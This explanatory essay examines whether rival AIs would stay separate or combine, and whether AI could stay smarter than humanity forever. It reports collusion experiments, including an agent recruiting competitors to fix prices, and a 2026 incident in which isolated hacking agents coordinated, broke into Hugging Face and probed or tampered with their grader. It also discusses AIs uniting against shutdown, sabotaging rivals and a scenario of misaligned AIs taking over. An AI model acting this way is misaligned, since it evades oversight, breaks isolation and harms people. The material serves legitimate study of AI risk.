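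Hanson also describes alignment as enslavement or mind control. That might fairly describe a serum Bostrom imagines, which parents could inject to guarantee that their child will choose to take over the family farm. But unlike a future AI, the child already exists. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed. Retraining an AI that already has its own goals is more like using the serum.

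Carlsmith nevertheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort with trying to control all later values. In his next essay, Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful mind with slightly wrong goals could create a worthless future. Two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but lead to very different results when taken to extremes. Carlsmith quotes Alexander's example of a utilitarian and a religious believer who both give to charity. With unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

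But people's values differ too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to see everyone enjoy perfect experiences inside a machine, which Yudkowsky thinks would make the future worthless. If small differences in values are disastrous, you can't trust other people with the future, or even yourself tomorrow, because a book you read tonight might change your mind. Carlsmith uses this conclusion, which he doesn't attribute to Yudkowsky, to warn against judging others by whether we would want them to rule the universe alone, since that is an extremely high standard.

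People usually don't need to meet that standard, because nobody has enough power to rule everyone else. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ordinary population growth also adds agents who don't fully share our values. Each person would have more relative power in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but the commenter doubted that the smaller world would be better for them. The commenter thought the same might apply to adding AIs, provided they weren't warlike and didn't unite against people.

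Carlsmith thinks a balance of power is important but doesn't make every successor acceptable, since AIs that want only staples or thumbtacks could balance one another's power in a world without people. He argues that those who hold good values don't have to rule the world, but at least some of them must have enough power to protect what they care about.

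## Would many AIs stay separate or come to act as one?

A balance of power among AIs protects people only while it lasts. It could end if one AI pulls so far ahead that the others can't stop it, or if rivals merge or sign a pact that none of them can break. The AIs could also stay rivals in most things but work together against people, as competing oil companies might lobby together against a fuel tax.

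### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two AIs improve along the same path, but one is L months behind the other. If capability doubles every d months, the leader is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. Capability here must be a quantity that can double, such as the length of the tasks an AI can finish or the amount of research it can do in a day.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a three-month lead |
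|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 20 times | about 8,000 times |

An army 1.7 times the size of its enemy's can easily lose. One that is 8,000 times the size almost certainly won't.

The table assumes that the doubling time never changes. If it does, the advantage grows or shrinks, and which of these happens depends on the returns to self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the usual model of an AI that helps to improve itself. If A is its capability and Ȧ is the rate at which A grows, then

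Ȧ = kA^r,

where k is a constant and r measures the returns. When r is 1, growth is exponential and a three-month lead is always worth the same factor.

When r is below 1, the lead matters less over time. For example, if r is 0.5, capability eventually grows with the square of time. A year after the leader starts, it is about 1.8 times as capable as a rival that started three months later, but after ten years, only 1.05 times.

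When r is above 1, the growth curve rises to infinity at a finite date. If r is 2, the leader is twice as capable as its rival three months before that date, four times as capable one month before, and 31 times as capable three days before. Nobody expects a real AI to become infinitely capable, so something must slow the leader down before then. The rival could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop it.

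### How often the leader can improve

The length of one improvement cycle, in which an AI helps to build a better AI, also limits how fast a lead can grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this length the generation time. If it stays fixed, AI capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of improvements fit into that time.

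Suppose it takes six months to build and test a successor. A leader with a three-month lead will finish each generation three months before its rival, so it will be at most one generation ahead. If a cycle takes a week, the same leader can be 13 generations ahead.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" and works out how strong the feedback must be for small gains to grow from one cycle to the next.

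R = χa/σ.

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and release. σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress, since researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Suppose an improvement could make research 12 percent more productive, three-quarters of that gain survives, and the next improvement becomes 6 percent harder. R is then (12 × 0.75)/6, or 1.5. Gains grow when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

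In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips makes progress faster without changing R. Even with unlimited resources, a small extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can at most double every six months. A developer that wants its lead to grow faster has to shorten the cycle.

Burtsev also shows why a lead may stop growing. As good ideas run out, σ rises and R falls below 1, although a new method could start the process again. The leader keeps whatever it has already gained, so even a short period of strong feedback could matter.

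Rivals also learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories turns a small gain into a further gain 0.7 times as large, so its progress would fade if it worked alone. If the other laboratory's gain adds another 0.5, the total is 1.2, and progress in both speeds up. In Burtsev's terms, the whole field can amplify its own progress even when no single laboratory can.

The leader therefore benefits from secrecy. In one of Burtsev's invented scenarios, the gaps between three closed laboratories with different amounts of internal feedback gradually widen. In another, sharing among laboratories cuts the time between human-level and superhuman AI from about 6.1 years to 2.8. Sharing may keep rivals closer together, but it can also give people less time to prepare. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't forecasts.

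The leading AI might also hesitate to build a more capable successor that could turn against it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* argues that an AI has some of the same reasons as people to avoid building a more capable AI whose goals it can't verify. But if the leader holds back, a less cautious rival could overtake it.

### How long leaders have stayed ahead

No developer has kept a long lead since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) reports that GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about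 seven weeks.

The two highest scores in Epoch AI's table at that time were 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before then. The 0.3-point gap between the two models equals about a week of progress at that pace and is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

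Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also stay fairly close. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best of them trail the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months, so the size of the lag depends on how one measures it. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range: four to 14).

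These figures suggest that several developers can build AIs of similar strength, but they are weaker evidence about who could gain control of the world. The Decoder counts changes in the leading model, which may include a company replacing its own. A developer may be using a much better model internally before anyone outside can test it. Two companies with equal scores can also have very different numbers of chips.

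A long lead isn't enough by itself to keep a developer ahead. GPT-4 led for a year, and OpenAI gained customers and investment, but its competitors still caught up. GPT-4 couldn't do much of the work of designing its successor, though, so we can learn little from its example about an AI that could.

### Is AI progress already feeding itself?

The current pattern could change quickly if AI research began to speed itself up without needing more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration, and its rough calculation suggests that the acceleration hasn't started.

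They multiply three effects. One is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this number at 1. Another is how much better algorithms raise an AI's capability. When an algorithm becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, the model's score on Epoch's index rises by roughly 6.5 points, so they use 6.5. The remaining effect, ε, is how much one extra point raises research productivity. Acceleration sustains itself if

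1 × ε × 6.5 > 1.

This means ε has to exceed about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that its models made them about four times as productive. If their productivity rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

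Cunningham and colleagues say the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be well below 9 percent. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they think the effect has been growing because better models can now take over research tasks that early models couldn't attempt. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

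Two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Companies don't publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and nobody has run a good trial of how much one extra point on the index helps a research team.

Several shortages might also stop an acceleration after it begins. A thousand AI researchers can suggest ideas quickly, but they may have to wait for chips to test them on. Some better algorithms work only with more training, and developers may run short of useful data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

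Self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't necessarily produce a single winner. If every developer reached that point within a few weeks of each other and copied the others' discoveries, they might all speed up together. A lead can also be large without self-sustaining acceleration. In the table above, the leader is eight times as capable when capability doubles every month, even though its doubling time never gets shorter.

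### From intelligence to power

A more capable AI still has to use its advantage before its rivals catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. They illustrate the pace by compressing twentieth-century history, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A country three months ahead would be nearly halfway from the discovery to the test before its rival began.

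But not everything would speed up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where an AI can make progress by reasoning or running simulations. Drug development would speed up less because it needs slow experiments. Construction would also take time, so a factory that an AI might design in an afternoon could still take two years to build. People and institutions also take time to make decisions.

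A leader that has to outgrow the rest of the economy may therefore need years. It could act much sooner by breaking into its rivals' computers and sabotaging the training of their AIs. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, sabotage that takes a week would fit easily into a three-month lead, but winning an election or buying up the world's chips probably wouldn't.

Cunningham and colleagues expect software to be among the first areas to accelerate, so the leader might gain most in the skill it needs for this kind of attack. But its rivals' AIs would also be improving at software, and could look for weaknesses in their own defences before the leader found them.

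Hardware can also offset an advantage in intelligence. If the leader's software does 1.7 times as much work per chip but a rival has twice as many chips, the rival can do more work in total. Greater numbers don't always make up for less skill, though. A large army can defeat a small one with a better general, but a large team of average chess players doesn't play like a world champion. The rival might still lose if the leader can think of plans that no number of weaker AIs would notice, and nobody knows how often that happens.

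### Why AIs might keep promises that states can't

Rivals of similar strength could also give up their independence by agreement. Suppose two AIs are preparing for war. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the fighting would destroy 20 percent of the resources they both want. On average, war gives the stronger AI 48 percent of the original resources and the weaker one 32 percent. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 48 and 68 percent is better for both.

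The same arithmetic applies to human states, and they still fight. One reason is that they hide their weapons and exaggerate their strength, so they disagree about who would win. Another is that they can't credibly promise to keep an agreement after the balance of power changes. If the stronger AI will have a 90 percent chance of winning next year, it may demand a new deal then. The weaker AI can expect 32 percent if it fights now but only 8 percent if it fights next year, so it has a reason to attack now. Some German leaders favoured war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become stronger. This problem could be much worse among AIs that can double their capability in months.

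But AIs may be able to trust each other to keep agreements by inspecting each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Because an AI is a program, a rival could run a copy of it in thousands of test situations to see whether it would keep its word. No government can test a foreign president this way. An AI might also rewrite itself so that it no longer wants to break the agreement, and let the other side check the change.

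Two AIs could go further and replace themselves with a single successor. If one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, they might build an AI that will always use 60 percent of its resources for paperclips and 40 percent for staples. Neither original AI would be around to demand a better deal, even if it would have grown faster than the other. This merger would be more complete than any treaty between countries, because the new AI wouldn't have to contain separate paperclip and staple factions, as a merged state contains two populations with their own loyalties.

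*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes one way rival AIs might come to act as one. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They arrange a peace deal between their countries under which Consensus-1, a successor they design together, will replace them both. People believe that Consensus-1 will serve humanity, but it serves the goals of the two AIs that built it and later kills almost everyone. This ending is invented, so it isn't evidence that real AIs would act this way, but it shows how people might mistake an agreement between AIs for a solution to a conflict between countries.

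Such agreements might not be easy. An AI could have another AI's code and still not understand its goals, as engineers already find with their own models. A superhuman AI might be much better at working out those goals, but the AI it was inspecting might also be much better at hiding them. The inspected AI could offer an honest copy while a dishonest one ran in another building. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the world's powerful computers.

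Inspection can also be dangerous. An AI that shows a rival exactly how it thinks also shows the rival how to deceive it or break into it. Building a successor together on neutral computers avoids some of this danger, but then each side has to check that the other hasn't hidden a flaw in the design, which the less capable AI might not be able to do.

The argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* also applies to mergers. An AI that can't tell whether its own successor would share its goals can hardly trust one that its enemy helped design. A reliable way to check a new mind's goals would make both self-improvement and merging safer, so it could help one AI extend its lead faster and also make a merger more attractive to its rivals.

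The number of AIs also matters. Two AIs need only check each other, but a thousand would need 499,500 checks if every pair did the same. They could appoint a shared inspector instead, but they would all have to trust it. A small group might also sign the pact first and then threaten the rest into joining.

A pact among AIs need not be bad for people. It might be a constitution that protects human rights and property. But to avoid being left out, people would need to help write the terms or have a reliable ally among those who did.

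### Could rivals unite against people?

Separate AIs could act together against people if they agreed on just one thing, such as preventing people from shutting them down, even while competing for everything else.

Any such plan has to stay secret while people are still strong enough to stop it. Suppose 100 AIs have to keep quiet, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of warning people. The chance that none of them warns people is about 37 percent. With 1,000 AIs, it is about 0.004 percent. People could make a warning more likely by rewarding an AI that exposes the others, although the AI would have to believe that people would still be able to deliver the reward.

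The calculation is much less reassuring if the AIs are copies of one model. Lo and Zhao point out that copies with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can fail at the same time. If a message persuades one copy to keep quiet, it may persuade all of them. People who want AIs to watch one another should therefore use models that differ as much as possible.

Experiments with groups of language models offer some early evidence about cooperation. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a model shared a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent chose how much to catch, the agents talked, and the remaining fish doubled, up to the limit. Each agent could have caught 10 tons a month forever. Yet across this game and two similar ones, even the best model kept its resource going for the full year in fewer than 54 percent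 of runs. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Those models are now old, but greater skill at reasoning doesn't always lead to more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents decide how much to contribute to a common fund that benefited the whole group. The agents could also join a group whose members could punish one another. Some ordinary language models cooperated well, while models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o1 series, tended to leave the contributing to others.

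Agents have been better at cooperating when they run businesses. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They saw earlier prices but couldn't talk to each other. They still overcharged, as did the pricing agents Trivedi and colleagues describe, and small changes in their instructions affected how high the prices went. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had recruited three competitors to fix prices.

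Models may also favour one another without planning to. *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose between products, scientific papers and films from two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models tended to choose whatever the AI had described, and this tendency was stronger than in human judges. The models may only be responding to a certain style of writing, but if such a model screened job applications, a person who wrote their own could still be rejected because of it.

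None of these agents was trying to take power from people. The lake and the common fund show that copies of the same model don't automatically cooperate, even when all of them would gain from it. The pricing agents set high prices because they were rewarded for it, and they needed no secret language or shared loyalty to AIs to do so.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when some of the agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported on the incident that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

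METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. Lo and Zhao similarly note that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

This is stronger evidence than a game about fish, because the agents broke into a real company and nobody had arranged for them to work together. It shows that agents meant to be separate may not stay separate. Any plan to have those agents check one another would have relied on a barrier that had already failed.

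But the agents came from one developer and faced the same test, so they had an unusually strong reason to help one another. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether an OpenAI agent would join a Google agent against both companies. It also doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm people. About 500 of them didn't take part, which isn't reassuring by itself because an agent that stays out of an attack may still fail to report it.

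Superhuman AIs might cooperate better than these agents because they could write safer contracts and detect lies. But they might also have more varied goals, or see more clearly when betraying an ally would benefit them, which would make cooperation harder. We can't tell from present experiments which effect would be stronger. A useful test would mix agents from several developers, offer them a real gain from acting together against a human supervisor, and reward any agent that reported the others. Researchers could vary the reward, the differences among the models and the agents' ability to inspect one another, and repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether collusion becomes more common. A clever enough AI might recognise the test and behave well until it was over, so even a long series of good results would be more convincing if researchers could also tell what the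 agents were trying to do.

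## Could any AI stay smarter than humanity forever?

Even if rival AIs never unite against people, they could all remain smarter than people forever. People would then always depend on AIs to explain the bargains AIs make. If the intelligence gap instead closes after a century or two, humanity may only have to survive a dangerous period.

### Smarter in what way, and than whom?

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, like a company or a scientific field, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do algebra and dogs can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of this part of his book, compares the three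 forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

The forms suit different tasks. Someone thinking ten times as fast could find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a very fast mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a deeper one. Machines have a lot of room to improve, because their components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and don't have to fit inside a skull.

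"Humanity" can mean one person or everyone working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a harder standard than beating the best individual. People can also use tools, alter their bodies or perhaps copy themselves into computers, so an AI that stays smarter than unaided people forever might not stay smarter than people enhanced in these ways.

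Whether an AI could stay smarter than humanity forever depends on what keeps the gap between them open. If brain cells can't do what chips can, the gap will last as long as people think with brain cells. If competition keeps it open, the leading AIs have to keep improving. If a ruler bans human enhancement, the ban lasts only until someone lifts it, though a powerful enough AI could prevent that forever.

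### Deutsch's case for equality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no mind can be superhuman in kind. He accepts that machines can be faster and have more memory, but he thinks people can understand anything that anyone can explain, so no AI could have an idea permanently beyond them.

Deutsch's argument has a part about hardware and a part about software. He argues that a brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory, so the two can differ only in speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he adds that the same reasoning applies to any special part of the brain that people might need for love or mathematical insight, because an artificial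 part that sent the same signals could replace it, as in Moravec's imagined surgery.

The software part concerns ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that once people have enough speed and memory, the only remaining barrier would be something in the world that has no explanation, and he sees no reason to believe such a thing exists. He concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

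History gives him some support. Human brains have changed little in the past ten thousand years, yet people have gone from counting on their fingers to quantum mechanics, with the help of writing, mathematics and machines.

Two leading AI researchers had a similar argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's view that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that it was amazing people could invent chess at all. He thinks brains can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. But this doesn't refute LeCun, whose complaint was that people don't have enough memory.

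### What universality leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), objects that Deutsch's reasoning would also show that Häggström can't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since both are universal explainers. He also points out that robots able to exterminate people would be unequal to them in at least one important sense. A commenter replied that Deutsch never said robots couldn't wipe out humanity. The reply is fair, because Deutsch's argument is about what people can come to understand. So he could be right even if people lost every contest with an AI.

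Speed alone could make a huge difference. A mind a thousand times faster than a person's would get through the thinking of a fifty-year career in 18 days. If a human committee took a month to study its proposal, the AI would have the equivalent of 83 years to prepare the next one.

Humanity's numbers may not be enough to match a much smarter AI. A commenter on Häggström's post quoted the claim that an AI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people, which would be reassuring, since there are more than eight billion of us. But if every step of a problem depends on the one before, a thousand people may finish no sooner than one. Adding scientists also seems to help less than one might expect. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to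 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. Another commenter thought this was mainly because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The estimate depends heavily on which advances count as significant, but it gives little reason to think a billion ordinary thinkers could match a single very deep one.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. A clerk working through a language model with 100 billion weights by hand would need about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word, which would take more than 6,000 years at one per second. Afterwards he would know which word came out, but he might have no idea why. Even though brains can run any program, Deutsch's argument therefore also needs people to be able to turn any such calculation into an explanation they can follow, and nobody has proved that they can.

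It is hard to find a counterexample, because people can't easily describe an idea they are unable to have. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects tasks that people might never learn. In one, LeCun imagines fitting an infant with a device that scrambles the order of the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each eye to the brain. All the information still arrives, but LeCun thinks the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long an average person would need to learn a task. If it is more than 120 years, no human will ever learn it, though a fast computer might do so in seconds.

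These examples show that unaided people have limits, but they are weaker evidence against Deutsch, who would let the child use a second device to put the fibres back in order.

Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and struggle with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch thought nearly all of them could learn it, and that culture and interest hold them back rather than their brains. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel replied that identical twins adopted by different families still get very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some trait in the twins that researchers haven't identified.

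Patel's explanation is simpler. Even if Deutsch is right about the cause, differences between people often last a lifetime, so people who could in principle understand an AI might never do so. Deutsch's promise of equality also depends on expanding a brain's speed and memory, which Patel doubts anyone can do easily.

### A model with a ceiling

Whether the gap lasts depends a lot on whether intelligence has an upper limit, and on whether people and AIs have the same one. Suppose 100 is the highest possible score on some measure of ability. An AI starts at 90 and people start at 10, and each closes half its remaining distance to 100 every decade. The table compares this with a case where biology limits people to 20.

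| Decades | AI | People, limit of 100 | Gap | People, limit of 20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 95 | 55 | 40 | 15 | 80 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 88.8 | 10 | 18.8 | 80 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 0.6 | 19.9 | 80 |

With a shared limit, the gap after n decades is 80 × (1/2)^n, which is below 1 after seven decades. Even if people learned more slowly than the AI, closing only a tenth of their remaining distance to the limit each decade, they would come within one point of the AI in about 430 years. If people's limit were 20 instead, they would improve at the same pace as the AI and never narrow the gap.

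A small gap can still matter. Suppose the score is the percentage of problems a mind can solve. At the start, people fail at 90 percent and the AI at 10 percent. After seven decades, both fail at fewer than 1 percent, but people still fail nine times as often. That probably wouldn't matter if they were neighbours running separate farms, but it could matter a great deal if they were at war and one mistake could lose the war.

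The model also starts with the AI close to the limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth which looks exponential often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve. The simplest equation for such a curve is

Ȧ = kA − kA²/K,

where K is the limit. While A, the AI's capability, is small, the second term hardly matters and growth is nearly exponential. Near the limit the two terms almost cancel, and growth stops.

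A lead that is growing quickly can look permanent and still shrink later. Suppose the limit is 1,000, the leader starts at 1 and doubles every year at first, and the follower takes the same path three years later. The leader is about 7 points ahead after three years, 468 points ahead after 11 years, and about 7 points ahead again after 20 years. But if the limit is a million times higher than anything people can reach, they may have to wait a very long time for the leader to slow down.

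### Is there a ceiling, and do people share it?

Physics sets some limit, because a computer with a fixed supply of energy can do only so many calculations. Building a bigger computer doesn't get around this entirely. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, and a modern chip can go through more than 100 million steps in that time, so a mind the size of the planet would spend much of its time waiting for signals to travel between its parts.

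Some tasks have a limit that people have already reached. A ten-year-old can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and then no AI can beat her. In other tasks, more intelligence soon stops helping. Small disturbances in the air grow so quickly that even a brilliant forecaster can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. But AIs already play chess far better than any person, and nobody knows whether running a war or an economy is more like chess or like forecasting next year's rain.

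Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, which they call Universal AI. They expect shortages and other obstacles to bend any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when this would happen. They also say even an AI far beyond human level wouldn't be omnipotent, and might be unable to cure ageing or upload a brain.

Whether people share the limit depends on how much they rely on their biological brains. An unaided brain has to run on about 20 watts inside a skull, so its limit is almost certainly lower than a machine's. A person copied into a computer could have the same hardware as an AI. People who keep their brains and use better tools are somewhere in between.

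### Could people keep up?

AI tools are the easiest way for people to keep up, and they are getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that pace, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Ordinary people could then use AI that only governments and the largest companies can afford now. But the best AIs would have improved too, so ordinary people might always be using AI that is only as capable as the best of a decade earlier.

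It is also unclear when a tool's intelligence counts as its user's. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that an abacus or computer that calculates faster than people isn't more intelligent than they are, because it is only a device they use. This reasoning works for a calculator, because its user chooses the sum and knows what the answer is for. But if a device also chooses the questions and decides what to do about the answers, its owner may contribute little beyond paying to run it.

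In a partnership between a person and a much faster AI, the person would slow things down. If an AI does 99 percent of a job a thousand times as fast as a person could, and a person does the remaining 1 percent at the usual speed, the whole job goes only about 91 times as fast. However fast the AI became, the whole job would always go less than 100 times as fast. Yampolskiy expects people to become a "useless bottleneck" in such a partnership and eventually to lose control of it, even if nobody formally removes them.

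Biological enhancement avoids this problem by improving the person, but it is slow. The geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. By 2025, companies in the United States were selling such predictions to parents. A child whose parents used one in 2026 will probably start work in the late 2040s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for only five of those years, AIs would have 100,000 times as much. Gene editing could have larger effects, but finding out how well it had worked would still take a generation.

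Brain implants could help people who are already adults. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink said it had 21 people in its trials, which let people with paralysis control a computer by thought. In 2023, two Californian teams used implants to turn attempted speech into text at about 60 to 80 words a minute. This is a great benefit to people who can't speak, but it is only about half the speed of conversation. A faster connection also wouldn't necessarily make anyone think faster.

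Copying a brain into a computer would help most, and it is probably the furthest away. In October 2024, scientists published a map of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain, and in April 2025 others published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. Scientists would also have to turn the map into a working copy. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet built a simulation that does everything the worm does.

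Superhuman AI might speed up all this research, so people could fall behind and later catch up. While catching up, they would be relying on AIs smarter than themselves to rebuild human minds.

### Would they still be humanity?

If there are ideas that an ordinary human mind can't grasp, even a copied person running a thousand times faster would need a redesign to keep up with AIs. But such a redesign might not count as keeping up. Deutsch told Patel that one could in principle turn an ape's mind into a human one by changing its neurons one by one, although he thought doing so would be highly immoral. The result would be a person in an ape's body, and few people would say that apes had caught up with humans. Likewise, if an AI rebuilt your mind to work like its own, it might be more accurate to say that it had replaced you.

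Gradual change makes replacement harder to recognise. Suppose a woman adds memory to her brain in one decade and speed in the next, and later adopts an AI's way of reasoning. If she still loves her children and wants roughly what she wanted before, most people would probably accept that she had kept up and was still herself. They might be less sure if she had given up those attachments because they slowed her down. People who want humans to understand the world may care most that she can still follow an argument, while those who want human values to shape the future need to know what she now values.

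Even if she is still herself, other people may not keep up. If a million people enhance themselves and more than eight billion can't afford to or don't want to, most of humanity will live among superior minds, just as it would among AIs. The enhanced million might be kinder to their former equals, but human history gives little reason to expect it.

### Never building superhuman AI

People could also avoid the gap by never building superhuman AI. Soares argues against this, partly because he expects that if humanity could never build superintelligence, an alien species or an AI built by one would eventually overpower it. In that case, he gave a 50 percent chance of losing to evolved aliens, a 30 percent chance of losing to their misaligned AI and a 20 percent chance of keeping control of our part of the universe. He called these numbers rough and unstable.

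They depend on several guesses. Soares thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away and that about a third of advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He also assumes that humanity couldn't defend itself without superintelligence, which is less certain if territory in space is easy to hold or people could use many narrower AIs. Carlsmith guesses that no rival civilisation is within reach.

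Soares's other reason doesn't depend on aliens. He thinks unaided people could slowly do much of what a superintelligence would do for them, provided that some of them were always free to leave and try something new. But he expects the future to be far worse without superintelligence than with an aligned one, because people can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once.

Soares argues only against giving up superhuman AI forever. He supports delaying it until people can align it, and a delay would lose little if aliens are as far away as he assumes. Light from the nearest ones would take 100 million years to get here, and a thousand-year delay is 0.001 percent of that. If he's right that an AI built with present methods would probably destroy everything people care about, even a small improvement in those odds would be worth a very long wait.

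### Living with minds that stay ahead

Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. If that is right, and some AIs do stay smarter than people forever, people could expect to lose that position. Losing it wouldn't necessarily make their lives bad, since people already live under the power of cleverer people and some of them live very well.

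| Position | Who chooses what happens | What the weaker party can do about bad treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Child | The parent, until the child grows up | Very little, unless other adults help |
| Pet | The owner | Almost nothing |
| Client | The client, with expert advice | Dismiss the expert, hire another or sue |
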